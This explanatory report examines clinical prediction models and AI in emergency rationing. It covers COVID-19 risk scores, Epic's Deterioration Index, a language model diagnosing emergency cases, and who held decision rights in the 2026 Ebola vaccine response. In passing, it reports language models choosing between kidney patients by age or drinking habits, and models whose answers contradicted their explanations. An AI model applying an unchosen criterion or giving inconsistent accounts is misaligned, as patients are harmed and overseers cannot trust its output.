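On three sets of homelessness records, Llama had the fewest circles but Qwen gave the most stable order, so Pokharel and colleagues recommend checking both measures. A hospital could start by comparing all 435 pairs of 30 patients. If circles are common, more comparisons will not help, because the rate of circles stayed roughly constant as the number of patients grew. If circles are rare but the order still shifts between runs, more comparisons should steady it.

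Models of this size are far weaker than the leading systems of late 2026, so the exact figures may not apply to them. The models' answers sometimes named one patient while their explanations favored the other, and the researchers had to use a second model to determine which patient was meant. Above all, the tests measure consistency and cannot detect a bias that a model applies every time. SOFA would get a perfect score on both tests, because ranking patients by a single total never produces a circle, yet it overestimated the risk of death for Black patients.

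## Whether a model works in the emergency at hand

A model can rank patients consistently and still predict badly, and one that predicted well last year can predict badly this year. The usual cause is distribution change, meaning that the patients, the disease or the treatment no longer resemble those in the model's training data. An emergency can change all three within weeks.

### Why good models fail in emergencies

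In early 2020 no hospital had past records of COVID-19, so every predictor already in use was based on other illnesses. SOFA, which predicted COVID-19 deaths poorly, came from work on sepsis. Researchers who want to predict deaths from Bundibugyo virus have a similar problem because the species is rare. They must rely on a few past cases or on data from outbreaks of other Ebola viruses.

The mix of patients changes too. *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* reports that 4.21% of ordinary patients deteriorated seriously in hospital, compared with 20.6% of COVID-19 patients. Suppose an alert goes off for half of the patients who will deteriorate and for 10% of those who won't. Among 1,000 ordinary patients, it goes off for 117, and 21 of those (18%) deteriorate. Among 1,000 COVID-19 patients, it goes off for 182, and 103 of those (57%) deteriorate. A nurse who had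 learned to treat the alert as a probable false alarm would be wrong about most alerts for COVID-19 patients.

The same study attributes the higher rate partly to doctors treating an unknown disease aggressively. Many of these models predict transfer to intensive care, which depends on doctors' decisions as well as on the illness. If a hospital changes its policy on whom to transfer, the model's accuracy changes even when the patients are no sicker. *Comparison of in-hospital mortality risk prediction models from COVID-19* adds that patients differ from place to place and that clinical practice shifts over time. Erich Huang, chief officer for data quality at Duke Health, told the journalist Elise Reuter that a model suited to last month's conditions might not suit next month's (*In scramble to respond to Covid-19, hospitals turned to models*, 2021).

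Surges also make the data less reliable. Busy staff skip measurements, as they did with SOFA's components in New York, and case counts depend on who can get a test. Outcomes go missing as well. Ziad Obermeyer, who studies machine learning in healthcare at Berkeley, pointed out to Reuter that a hospital's own records don't show whether a patient who was sent home died elsewhere.

A model can also change the outcomes it predicts. Imagine 100 patients with a predicted 40% risk of death. The warning prompts staff to treat them early, and 20 die instead of 40. In the records, the model appears to have predicted twice the true risk, although it was right about what would have happened without the warning. It is more dangerous when a prediction helps bring about the deaths it predicts. If a hospital withholds ventilators from patients predicted to die, nearly all of them will die, and the records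 will seem to confirm the model. Nobody can then tell which patients would have lived with a ventilator, and a new model trained on those records will repeat the mistake.

### Right order, wrong numbers

Discrimination is how well a model separates patients who will have an outcome from those who won't. The AUC and the C index both measure it, and they are equal when the outcome is yes or no. A model can discriminate well and still be badly calibrated, as in this invented example of 300 patients during a surge.

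| Group of 100 patients | Predicted risk of deteriorating | Predicted number | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 5% | 5 | 20 |
| Medium risk | 10% | 10 | 40 |
| High risk | 20% | 20 | 80 |
| All 300 | – | 35 | 140 |

The model ranks the groups correctly, with a respectable AUC of 0.77, but four times as many patients deteriorated as it predicted. Multiplying every prediction by four would make the calibration perfect without changing the AUC, because the patients would stay in the same order. A high AUC therefore does not show that the predicted risks are accurate.

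How much this matters depends on how the hospital uses the output. A doctor with one free bed who needs only to see patients ranked by risk could still use the model. But a manager who set aside 35 intensive-care beds based on the model's output would need 140, and a rule that sent home everyone with a predicted risk of 5% or less would send home a group in which one patient in five deteriorates.

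Miscalibration does disturb the order when it affects some patients more than others, as it did when SOFA overestimated Black patients' risk.

### What two reviews of COVID-19 models found

Researchers produced new COVID-19 models very quickly, and other researchers checked them almost as quickly. *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020), a continually updated "living" review in the *BMJ*, had identified 66 models by early April 2020. It rated every one at high or unclear risk of bias and recommended none for use. "Bias" here means flaws in a study that are likely to make a model look better than it is, not unfairness between groups, although a model can have both.

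The final version of Wynants and colleagues' review covers studies up to February 2021 and has 731 entries, each a new model or a test of an existing one. They concentrated on the 606 that predicted who would catch COVID-19 or how patients would fare. Of these, 29 had a low risk of bias, 32 an unclear risk and 545 a high risk. The most common faults were too few patients (67% of the entries) and poor or incomplete measurement of performance (56%). Researchers had not published the equation for 262 of the 381 newly developed models, so nobody else could check those models fully.

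Even in studies at low risk of bias, models performed worse when tested on outside data. The C index ranged from 0.77 to 0.93 in the studies that developed a model and from 0.56 to 0.78 in the outside tests. Wynants and colleagues named five models or families of models with adequate performance, including the QCovid models and the ISARIC4C Deterioration model, but still advised validating models at low risk of bias before clinical use.

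Models that read chest X-rays and CT scans did worse. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, found 2,212 papers from the first nine months of 2020 and read 319 in full. After discarding those with too little documentation or poor methods, they examined 61 in detail and judged none of the models fit for clinical use. (The published version has 62 studies and the same verdict, according to Healthcare in Europe.)

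Of the 61 papers, 47 tested the model only on data from the same source as its training data. In another, the supposedly external test used a collection of images that already contained the training images. Several papers used scans of children as the healthy comparison group. Children seldom had COVID-19, so a model could score well by learning to tell children from adults, which would not help a doctor work out which adults had the disease.

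A few models passed, and most of the faults were ordinary ones that a statistician could have caught before publication, so neither review shows that prediction is impossible in a new epidemic. But for a hospital choosing a model in 2020, a published accuracy figure was poor evidence that the model would work on its own wards.

### The Epic Deterioration Index

The Deterioration Index, probably the most widely used predictor for COVID-19 patients in American hospitals, predated the disease. Epic, which sells electronic health records, built it with machine learning on data from three healthcare organisations between 2012 and 2016. Every 15 minutes the software turns a patient's age, vital signs, nursing assessments and laboratory results into a score from 0 to 100. A higher score means a greater risk that the patient will need an emergency response or intensive care, or will die, within 12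 to 38 hours. Epic keeps the details of the formula secret.

In April 2020, Epic's *Artificial Intelligence Triggers Fast, Lifesaving Care for COVID-19 Patients* (2020) quoted a doctor in Washington state who said the company's index was "helping save lives". Two days later, the news outlet STAT reported that dozens of hospitals were using the index on COVID-19 patients while many struggled to validate it for the new disease. Doctors said they could not wait for validation, which might take months or years, according to the summary in KFF Health News' *'Err On The Side Of Patient Care'* (2020). By 18 May, more than 50 health systems were using the index, according to Epic (2020). A year later, two people who worked in hospitals with the index wrote in Undark (2021) that hundreds of hospitals displayed it on the chart of every admitted patient.

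The University of Michigan's hospital system considered giving the index a larger role. In March 2020 its leaders expected at least three times as many patients as their 1,000 beds could hold, and they prepared a field hospital for stable patients in an indoor running track. According to Reuter, they turned to the index two weeks before the planned opening to help decide whom to send there, though no peer-reviewed study had shown how well it worked.

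Singh, Valley and colleagues (2021) at Michigan then carried out the first published independent test, *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients*. They examined 392 hospital stays by COVID-19 patients between March and May 2020. In 103, the patient needed intensive care or a ventilator, or died. The index had an AUC of 0.79.

At a cut-off of 68.8, which the team's intensive-care doctors helped to choose, the index marked 14% of stays as high risk. The patient did deteriorate in 74% of those stays, with a median warning of 24 hours. But only 39% of the 103 patients who deteriorated reached the cut-off in time, so a ward that relied on the alert alone would have missed most of them. The score also overstated the risk if staff read it as a percentage, and it fluctuated because it used only the latest value of each measurement.

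The team looked for a score low enough that a patient could safely move to the field hospital. Among patients whose score stayed below 37.9 for their first 48 hours, 90% did not deteriorate later, only nine percentage points higher than the 81% among all patients still in the study at 48 hours. "Is that enough to make a decision on? We didn't think so," Karandeep Singh told Reuter. The hospital might have used the cut-off in an extreme surge, but none occurred.

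An AUC of 0.79 looked modest compared with those of other COVID-19 models at the time. Singh and colleagues mention one with an AUC of 0.95, which its developers had built and tested on 133 patients using 75 predictors. With so many predictors and so few patients, a model can easily fit chance patterns in the sample, so a lower AUC from a sound external test is more informative.

Later studies show that the index's performance depended heavily on the hospital. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined seven studies of the index, covering 542,983 patients, and found the same average, 0.79. For COVID-19 patients, the figure was 0.80 and 0.79 in two Michigan studies but 0.63 in a third group of 500 patients. Even within the Yale New Haven system, it ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 across seven hospitals.

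*Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, Southwell and colleagues, 2023) evaluated more than five million scores from 13,737 patients. The index's ability to distinguish patients who would deteriorate from those who would not was acceptable when measured by individual score, but poor when measured by hospital stay. The per-stay result is more relevant to a ward, which needs to know whether an alert will ever go off for a patient who is going to deteriorate. The index also performed worse for American Indian and Alaska Native patients.

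Epic's own average for the index, 0.80, was close to the independent average, so the hospitals that trusted the company were not misled about the index's typical accuracy. But they could not have known this in April 2020, and trusting Epic about its sepsis model would have misled them. The company reported 0.76 to 0.83 for that model, while outside studies averaged 0.65. None of these figures shows whether patients did better because doctors could see a score.

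Of 80 hospitals that Reuter contacted, 26 replied, and 12 of those had used machine learning or automated decision systems in their pandemic response. UC San Francisco Health, Duke Health and Dignity Health declined to take the risk. Stanford started with Epic's index and then built its own model. By the time it had tested the model on 159 COVID-19 patients, cases had fallen, and Stanford shelved it.

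### A language model in the emergency department

The strongest recent evidence for AI in emergency departments concerns a different task, diagnosis. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (*Science*, 2026), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues took 76 real cases from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. They gave the text of the records to OpenAI's o1, a language model from 2024, and to two experienced physicians, and asked each for a list of possible diagnoses at three points in the patient's visit. Two other physicians graded the lists without being told which came from the model, and they could rarely tell.

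| Exact or very close diagnosis | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was largest at triage, where information is scarcest. It got 51 cases right, against 42 and 38. This was a much better test than most COVID-19 models had, because it used real, untidy records and blinded graders, and compared the model with people doing the same job. OpenAI has since released far stronger models, which would probably do better.

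The sample was small and came from one hospital, and the graders gave the same score only 54% of the time. In a separate experiment with written cases, the model was not significantly better than physicians at listing the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield objected that nobody had analysed which patients the model got wrong. The average would not show whether the errors fell mostly on elderly people or those who speak little English.

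Even a perfect diagnosis would not determine who should get a ventilator. In spring 2020 nearly all the patients waiting for one had the same diagnosis, COVID-19 pneumonia, so knowing it did not help doctors choose among them. Doctors also needed predictions of survival and a criterion for allocating ventilators. Later tests can show whether a diagnosis was right, but nobody can observe how a patient would have done with the treatment that went to someone else.

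The scoring also differs. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the paper, explains that a list earns full marks on the graders' scale if the correct diagnosis appears anywhere on it, so adding a possibility does not lower the score. But a ventilator can go to only one patient, so adding one person to the list means removing another.

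The *Science* paper notes that emergency decisions often concern triage, immediate treatment and where to send the patient. It calls for prospective trials, which follow patients from the moment staff start using a system. Such a trial could show whether a second opinion from a model leads to faster treatment or fewer deaths. To support rationing, the trial would also have to run during a real or simulated shortage and record what happened to patients who went without the scarce resource.

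### What to check before use

Regulators did little of this checking during COVID-19. The US Food and Drug Administration had not cleared any of the models that the hospitals in Reuter's study had developed themselves, so each hospital had to decide what counted as enough evidence.

The most useful check is silent running, in which the software scores real patients but staff don't see the results. Michigan had run Epic's index this way since late 2018, so when COVID-19 arrived, ten weeks of patients were enough for a first answer. Because the hidden scores could not affect treatment, the outcomes were a fair test of the predictions. A hospital should set the pass mark in advance and match it to the planned use. For a field hospital, the relevant measure is how many patients below the cut-off later deteriorate, which an AUC does not measure.

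Patients may die while a silent test runs, so doctors in April 2020 did not want to wait. How long a hospital can justify waiting depends on how it will use the score. If a nurse will simply see high-scoring patients sooner, a false alarm takes up a few minutes, and an imperfect index may be worth using at once, as long as staff keep watching the patients with low scores. If staff will send a patient to a running track or take away a ventilator because of a low score, a mistake can kill, and the hospital should have local results first. Testing the model on stored records from the first weeks of the outbreak is quicker, but it cannot show how clinicians will react to the scores.

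Subgroup checks repeat the test for patients of different ages, sexes, races and languages, and for each hospital in a system. Mount Sinai in New York did this for its own COVID-19 model and found that results sometimes differed between its hospitals. Small groups give imprecise results. If 20 patients in a group deteriorate and the model flags eight of them, its true detection rate for that group could be anywhere from roughly 20% to 60%. Stanford had too few patients to test its model separately on Black and Hispanic people. Singh and colleagues found no evidence of bias against Black patients but warned that their data could not rule it out. A small hospital may have to pool its results with those of other hospitals. Until it does, it should record that it doesn't know whether the model works equally well for each group.

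A monitoring plan continues the comparison of predicted with observed outcomes after staff start to see the scores. It should state who makes the comparison, how often, and what gap will trigger a review. In a fast outbreak, a weekly count is more useful than an annual audit. If the model predicted 20 deaths and 35 patients died, somebody should ask why before the next week's decisions. The plan also has to include following up patients after they leave the hospital and recording how staff responded to each alert. Otherwise reviewers cannot tell a false alarm from an alert that helped save a patient.

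Monitoring achieves little unless a named person can switch the system off. That person needs to see the weekly figures, be reachable at night, and be able to act without waiting for a committee to meet. Staff also need to know what to use in place of the system's score. Cleveland Clinic used a risk calculator to choose which COVID-19 patients at home would get a daily call, because thousands had tested positive and its nurses could not call them all. Anyone who switched that calculator off would have had to tell the nurses the same day how to decide whom to call.

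## Who holds the right to decide

A decision right is recognised authority to set the allocation criterion, start or stop a system, decide a case, or overrule somebody else's decision. People call all of these powers "deciding", but someone who can switch a model off holds only one of them. The right to recommend is weaker, because whoever receives a recommendation may reject it. If a hospital chief promises only that "a human decides", patients don't know which of these powers the human has.

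### Six rights at three levels

The usual holders differ between a ward, a hospital and a country.

| Right | Bedside | Institution | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the criterion | Seldom anyone on the ward, because the protocol's writers did it earlier | Hospital leaders, with advice on ethics | Legislature, minister or health agency |
| Activate the system | Hospital chief or incident commander | Hospital chief, often after a state declaration | Governor, health director or minister |
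| Recommend | Treating doctor or triage team | Ethics or triage committee | Advisory committee |
| Decide a case | Triage officer, or the treating doctor if no protocol applies | Head of the department that is short of supplies | The official or agency that controls the supply |
| Overrule | Appeals panel or chief medical officer | Hospital board or regulator | Head of government, legislature or court |
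| Stop the system | Hospital chief or incident commander | Whoever activated it | Whoever declared the emergency, or a court |

One person rarely holds all the rights involved in a decision. When Idaho activated its crisis standards in 2021, a committee, the state health director and the hospitals each held a different right. This division delayed Idaho by about a day, and it meant that no one could start rationing alone.

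Leaving a decision right unassigned is more dangerous than dividing the rights up, yet many state crisis plans did not make clear who should act. If nobody sets the criterion for choosing between patients, the software may supply one, as some language models did when they chose between kidney patients strictly by age or by drinking habits. In 2020, New York's governor had the right to activate the ventilator protocol but did not, so doctors had a criterion but no authority to apply it.

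Less obviously, a case can go undecided because each person who could decide it expects someone else to. Suppose two doctors in charge of neighbouring wards each believe the other will assign the next ventilator. It will probably go to the patient who arrived first, and the hospital will have applied a first-come, first-served criterion that nobody chose.

When nobody is responsible for making recommendations, facts from the ward do not reach the people with authority. A nurse may know that the dialysis fluid will run out on Thursday while the hospital chief is still planning for the following week.

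If a laboratory mixes up two blood samples, a patient can drop from the first priority group to the last. The triage officer has followed the protocol correctly and has no reason to reopen the case, so the mistake will stand unless the treating doctor can take it to someone with the power to reverse it. Letting every senior doctor overrule the officer would be no better, since patients with forceful doctors would then move up the queue.

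A triage system that nobody has the authority to stop can remain in use after the shortage ends. For example, if 40 ventilators arrive on Friday but the protocol stays in force until a committee meets on Monday, the triage officer may spend the weekend refusing treatment that the hospital could provide.

### Who raises the alarm

Before anyone can activate a system, somebody has to notice the problem and tell the person with authority. In the United States, people still do most of this, according to three federal officials at a Washington event on 12 November 2026. MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, reported their remarks.

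Deena Disraelly, who works on preparedness at the US health department, said that the decision whether to "wake somebody up" in a state or local government at night still depends mainly on human judgement, which comes from experience and training. Her examples included recent chemical fires as well as health emergencies.

Henry Walke, who directs the Office of Readiness and Response at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said an alarm sometimes starts with a doctor's phone call rather than with analysts watching screens. The doctor might report an emergency-room patient who has symptoms of Ebola and has traveled to Central Africa. The agency discusses the case with the doctor and arranges a quick test. Walke wanted new technology alongside continued investment in staff. Saum Ghosh, who works on technology at the Food and Drug Administration, accepted that some algorithms work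 well in certain situations, but he wanted officials to be confident that a tool suits the situation before they deploy it.

These officials were describing their own agencies' practice. They gave no count of the alarms that people had missed or that software would have caught, so their remarks are evidence of who holds the right to decide, not of who would use it best. Software can also influence the decision without making it. If a program picks the ten reports that a duty officer reads each night, the officer cannot raise an alarm about a report the program left out.

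The person who raises the alarm usually has to act before the facts are known. WHO heard about the unknown illness in Mongbwalu ten days before a laboratory identified Bundibugyo virus, so an official who waited for certainty would have lost ten days.

### How Ervebo reached Congo's health workers

In the 2026 Ebola outbreak, almost every decision about the vaccine Ervebo belonged to a different body. Ervebo, made by Merck, is the only licensed Ebola vaccine. Regulators licensed it against the Zaire species of the virus, and nobody yet knows whether it protects against Bundibugyo. WHO's accounts of how Ervebo compared with other vaccines describe expert panels weighing the evidence and mention no AI system.

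WHO's Technical Advisory Group on candidate vaccine prioritisation met on 19 and 25 May and considered each vaccine's safety, potential efficacy, availability, and practicality of use (WHO, 2026). These aims conflicted. WHO announced on 28 May that the experts considered a single-dose vaccine from the International AIDS Vaccine Initiative the most promising, though it would probably need seven to nine months before a trial could begin. A vaccine from Oxford University might be ready in two or three months, but the experts wanted more animal data first. A panel that gave more weight to speed could have accepted the same evidence and ranked the Oxford vaccine higher.

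WHO also consulted its vaccine policy advisers, the Strategic Advisory Group of Experts on Immunization, about Ervebo. On the same day, it published guidance that countries should not use Ervebo against Bundibugyo outside controlled research. The evidence came mainly from laboratory work and small studies in monkeys, and the results were inconsistent. BIGG-REC, a database of health guidelines, records the certainty of that evidence as "very low".

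The prioritisation group met again on 31 July, after researchers had exposed vaccinated monkeys and ferrets to Bundibugyo virus. Preliminary data suggested some protection, particularly against death (Donmez, 2026). The group now recommended testing whether Ervebo works in a large Phase 3 trial, skipping the smaller Phase 2 study that normally comes first. WHO said a vaccine made for Bundibugyo could be added later.

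One member of the panel disagreed, according to *WHO calls for Phase III Ervebo vaccine trial amid Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak* (Beaney, 2026). The evidence had obvious weaknesses, because outside scientists had not reviewed all of it and some experiments used a research version of the vaccine instead of Merck's product. The panel also warned that Ervebo might prevent deaths without doing much to prevent illness or transmission. The members were unanimous on safety because hundreds of thousands of people in Africa had already received the vaccine.

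The July advice changed the group's view of whether a trial was worth running, but it still did not permit any country to vaccinate outside a trial.

In the second week of August, the Congolese government asked for doses of the Ebola vaccine Ervebo from the world's emergency stockpile. Xinhua's *DR Congo to use Ervebo vaccine in Ebola outbreak after 70,000-dose allocation* (2026) reports that the government called vaccination a "central pillar" of its efforts and had requested 500,000 doses on top of 2,000 already in Tshopo province. The stockpile is managed by the International Coordinating Group on Vaccine Provision, whose partners are WHO, UNICEF, the Red Cross federation and the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). On 17 August the group told the government it would immediately release 70,000 doses, 20,000 for a Phase 3 trial and 50,000 for health workers and others on the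 front line.

According to figures in allAfrica's *WHO and Africa CDC Welcome the Allocation of Ebola Vaccines*, about 223,000 doses had gone to outbreaks and preventive campaigns in several countries since the stockpile group took charge in 2021. Congo asked for more than twice that number, and the group released 14% of the request as an initial allocation.

SAGE met to reconsider the vaccine on 19 August, two days after the release. It found that the new data still did not show whether Ervebo gave people meaningful protection. WHO published the resulting guidance on 31 August and again recommended the vaccine only within research protocols. Congo's health minister, Roger Kamba, had already launched a vaccination campaign for frontline workers in Kisangani on 27 August (Tasamba, 2026, *La RDC lance une campagne de vaccination contre Ebola*).

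Congo did not necessarily defy WHO outright. A research director at Africa CDC told reporters that staff would collect data during the campaign to assess how well the vaccine worked, and WHO's guidance allowed observational studies as well as randomised trials. Peoples Gazette's *WHO restricts Ervebo vaccine use in Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026) describes two other uses that WHO allowed. WHO would accept use outside research in exceptional cases where research was not feasible, if reliable records allowed staff to follow the people they vaccinated. WHO also still recommended vaccinating health workers preventively in priority areas that had seen earlier Ebola outbreaks.

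That last recommendation may explain why WHO and Africa CDC described the 50,000 doses as in line with SAGE's current recommendations, although the published advice on Bundibugyo restricted Ervebo to research. A nurse in eastern Congo could receive the same injection as ordinary prevention against the Zaire species or as an experiment against Bundibugyo. But the government had asked for the doses for the Bundibugyo outbreak, so this explanation is incomplete.

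| Who | What they could decide | What they could not decide |
|---|---|---|
| WHO's prioritisation group | Which vaccines to recommend for trials first | Whether a trial would start, or who would get doses outside it |
| SAGE | What to advise WHO about using Ervebo | Congo's vaccination policy |
| WHO | What guidance to publish | Whether Congo would follow it |
| Congolese government | Whether to request doses, where to launch, and whether to allow use outside a trial | How many doses would leave the stockpile |
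| Stockpile group | How many doses to release, and for what purposes | Which towns and workers would come first |
| Individual health worker | Whether to accept the vaccine | Whether anyone would offer it |

WHO publishes guidance and is also one of the stockpile group's four partners. MSF helps to run the stockpile, studies the vaccine in Congo, and by November was also campaigning for wider use. These overlapping roles are not improper, and an organisation that treats patients will know things that a distant committee does not. But a minister who hears from MSF or WHO needs to know which role it is speaking in.

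### Treatment, research and consent

On 19 September, staff began vaccinating frontline workers in Bunia, but sources differ on what kind of programme this was. Bagalwa (2026), in *DR Congo Begins Ebola Vaccinations for Health Workers*, called it compassionate use, which lets doctors use a product in a serious situation without specific approval for that purpose. allAfrica's *Ebola*, a report from the United Nations' news service, called it a clinical trial. allAfrica's *MSF conduit une étude sur la vaccination contre Ebola* (2026) describes a study named BRAVO, which MSF and its research centre Epicentre run with the health ministry and others. The partners planned to vaccinate 20,000 workers in Ituri and North Kivu over three months and follow them for at least six more months.

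Whether giving a vaccine is labelled a study or compassionate use affects who has the right to decide a case. In a study, a protocol written in advance determines who may join, and the researchers have to follow up with participants. Under compassionate use, the health authorities have more freedom to choose recipients, but they may learn less about whether the vaccine worked.

It may also affect whether a worker feels able to refuse. MSF said that taking part in the trial and getting the vaccine were both voluntary. WHO and Africa CDC had asked that everyone offered Ervebo, inside or outside the trial, learn about its risks and unknowns and give informed consent. Yet Jeannot Elua, a doctor at a health facility in Bunia, told Bagalwa that health workers "don't really have a choice". He thought the vaccine beneficial and recalled that an earlier vaccination had been mandatory. His remark doesn't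 establish how most workers felt, but it shows that a worker can have a formal right to refuse and still not see refusal as an option in the job.

Ituri's military governor gave two reasons for putting frontline workers first: they were particularly exposed to the virus and deeply involved in the response. The first reason is about need and the second about usefulness to others. Both apply to a nurse in an Ebola ward. A patient's sister who has nursed him at home is also highly exposed, but she has no part in the official response, so only the first reason applies to her. A programme limited to frontline workers would leave her out, so choosing the group also sets an allocation criterion.

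Compassionate use continued in October, when staff vaccinated health workers in Beni. Africanews' *RDC-Ebola : le personnel soignant vacciné malgré les doutes sur l’efficacité du vaccin* (2026) described the programme in those terms and noted that researchers still had to find out whether the vaccine worked against this species. On 24 October WHO announced the launch of a clinical trial to test this.

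### The dispute over wider use

In November MSF called for an end to the restriction. Confirmed cases had risen from 5,208 in August to more than 10,900. Guyguy Manangama, an epidemiologist and deputy director of operations at MSF, argued that each month of waiting for a better vaccine exposed health workers, patients' contacts and communities to a deadly disease, according to Boursorama's *Ebola en RDC : MSF appelle à élargir d'urgence l'accès au vaccin Ervebo* (2026).

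MSF adds in its full statement, in allAfrica's *Ebola*, that contacts of confirmed patients could generally get Ervebo only by joining a trial, and that strict entry rules would keep most of them out. Its teams had also seen fewer confirmed infections among people who had received Ervebo before the outbreak, and signs of lower mortality in those who were infected. This evidence is encouraging but hard to interpret, because many people vaccinated in earlier outbreaks may have been health workers, who might take better precautions or reach treatment sooner than other people. A randomised trial avoids this problem by randomly assigning who gets the vaccine and when.

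WHO's experts gave more weight to the uncertainties. They had considered the laboratory results and the effect on public confidence, and they wanted trial data before any routine use. Better vaccines were also in development. In early November, WHO's expert groups recommended adding two vaccines designed for Bundibugyo to Tumaini, a trial already running in Congo, according to WHO's *Two new candidate vaccines to join Ebola trial as treatment research advances* (2026). MSF replied, in effect, that results were still months away and that children under 12 might wait longer.

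A hypothetical calculation shows why the two sides could agree on the science and still disagree. Suppose that 50,000 workers could get the Ervebo vaccine, and that without it 1,000 of them would catch Ebola and half of those would die. Suppose also that both sides accept a one-in-five chance that the vaccine halves the risk of death after infection, and a four-in-five chance that it does nothing.

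Without the vaccine, 500 workers die. The vaccine has a one-in-five chance of saving 250 of them, so the expected saving is 50 lives. But some vaccinated workers may feel safer than they are and take fewer precautions. If that raises infections by 10%, to 1,100, then 550 workers die if the vaccine does nothing and 275 if it works. The expected number of deaths is 0.8 × 550 + 0.2 × 275 = 495, so the expected saving falls from 50 lives to five.

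Immunologists can estimate the chance that the vaccine works, and people who know the wards can estimate how behaviour would change. Neither group's expertise settles the criterion for deciding, which is how to weigh workers' lives today against a delay in learning what protects everyone else. In this outbreak, SAGE advised on that criterion, WHO set one in its guidance, and the Congolese ministry applied a partly different one by widening access through compassionate use.

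### Advice and decision

The ministry's choice shows the difference between advice and decision more clearly than most cases, because it did not fully match the advice. Usually the two match, which makes it easy to mistake the adviser for the decision-maker.

In WHO's response to the Ebola outbreak, for example, the Emergency Committee assessed the situation and gave advice, and the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, made the decisions. After the committee met on 18 August, he issued recommendations to countries "considering the advice of the Committee", according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). The committee met again in November. Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026) reports that Tedros concurred with its advice and determined that the outbreak was still an international public-health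 emergency. Because they agreed, an observer could not have told from the outcome alone which of them held the right to decide.

Tedros decided what WHO would recommend, including faster vaccine trials and targeted checks on travellers who might have been exposed. Governments then had to decide how to respond. In a long chain, one body's decision is often a recommendation to the next, so asking "who decided?" makes sense only for a particular step.

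An advisory body can also hold a veto in practice. MSF wrote that the release of further doses was subject to SAGE's approval at a meeting on 17 November. SAGE's formal job is to advise WHO, and it does not control the doses. But if the bodies that do control them will not act without SAGE's approval, SAGE can block their release, and its members should expect people to question them as decision-makers.

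### When a score has become the decision

A score can in practice determine who gets treatment, even if its designers call it decision support and a named doctor signs every order.

The score decided the case if the patient would have received the ventilator with a different score and everything else about the patient and the shortage unchanged, but not if the doctor would have reached the same conclusion anyway.

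This is a better test than counting how often people agree with the score. Suppose two triage officers each agree with it in 95 cases out of 100, but one forms a view from the patient's record before looking at the score, while the other just looks at the score and signs. Then the software swaps two patients' scores. The first officer sees that a patient with healthy kidneys and normal blood pressure has a score of 14, and asks for a check. The second gives the ventilator to the wrong person. A hospital that tracked only agreement would have considered both officers equally careful.

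Under New York's protocol, changing a patient's SOFA score from 14 to 5 would move them from the last priority group to the first. The triage officer formally decides the case, but the state task force largely determined the outcome years earlier when it chose the cut-offs.

People are involved throughout. Doctors examine the patient, order the blood tests and judge how alert the patient is, which counts towards the score. A careless examination can change the result. But a doctor who records that a patient is drowsy is describing that patient's condition, without weighing the patient's claim against another's, and may not know that a single point separates two priority groups.

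Supporters of strict rules argue that the score should decide, because if officers felt free to depart from it, a patient's care would again depend on who was on duty. This is a good argument for a binding rule, but such a rule gives the right to decide to the people who wrote it. A hospital that accepts the argument should stop telling families that the officer made an individual judgement, and instead tell them who chose the cut-offs and who can change them.

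A patient's score alone does not determine whether they get a ventilator. A patient with a score of 9 may get one on Monday, when two are free, but not on Tuesday, when a higher-priority patient with a score of 5 needs the last one. The score's influence therefore depends on the shortage and on how well the score separates patients. Where most patients fall into the same priority group, as they would have in the St. Louis hospitals, the tie-breaking lottery settles more cases than the score does, and the triage officer's main task is to run the lottery fairly.

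## Approving a rule instead of each case

A triage officer with four patients can read every record, but nobody could have done that for the 1.7 million people England added to its COVID-19 shielding list in February 2021. The government advised people on this list to stay at home because the disease was especially dangerous for them. At two minutes a record, one full-time reviewer would have needed about 28 years.

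On that scale, officials oversee a ranking system by approving its rule in advance. They decide what information the system uses, how it turns that information into a score, which scores count as high, and what happens to people with high scores. They also set limits, such as whom the rule excludes and when it expires. Staff or software then apply the rule to everyone, and no official reviews a person's result unless somebody raises a problem.

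In case-by-case review, a person checks each result before it takes effect. A reviewer might notice that a woman whose record lists diabetes had it only during pregnancy. But a reviewer who sees one patient at a time will not notice that a score overstates the risk of a whole group, as SOFA did for Black patients. Someone who tests the rule on thousands of records can find that before it harms anyone. The danger of approving a rule is that a mistake in it affects everyone it fits, so a rule that is wrong about 1% of 1.7 million people makes 17,000 errors.

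### What an approval needs

Before approving a rule, officials need to test it on real data to see who ends up at the top and bottom of the list. Stanford's hospital apparently skipped this step with its rule for vaccinating staff, which put doctors and administrators working remotely ahead of junior doctors who saw patients every day, according to Marketplace's *Algorithms for vaccine distribution have a weakness* (2021).

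They should also publish the criteria, because the people a rule covers know things about their own lives that its designers do not. Publishing the criteria is of little use unless a named person has the authority and time to correct the result in individual cases. If even one in 50 of England's 1.7 million had phoned their doctor, doctors would have received 34,000 calls.

Monitoring matters more when officials approve a rule than it does at the bedside, because nobody sees the individual mistakes as they happen. An expiry date makes officials review the rule even if nobody complains. Without one, the rule stays in force until someone thinks to end it.

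The three systems below met these conditions to very different degrees. One was a learning system, one a statistical model and one a list of points.

### Eva at the Greek border

In the summer of 2020 Greece reopened to tourists with enough laboratory tests for about one in six arrivals. The government had planned to test travellers at random but instead adopted Eva, a reinforcement learning system, which adjusts its choices based on the results of earlier ones. In *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues explain how they designed Eva with Greek officials and epidemiologists. The version they describe ran at all 40 points of entry from 6 August to 30 October. In August and September it handled about 41,830 households and 5,400 tests a day.

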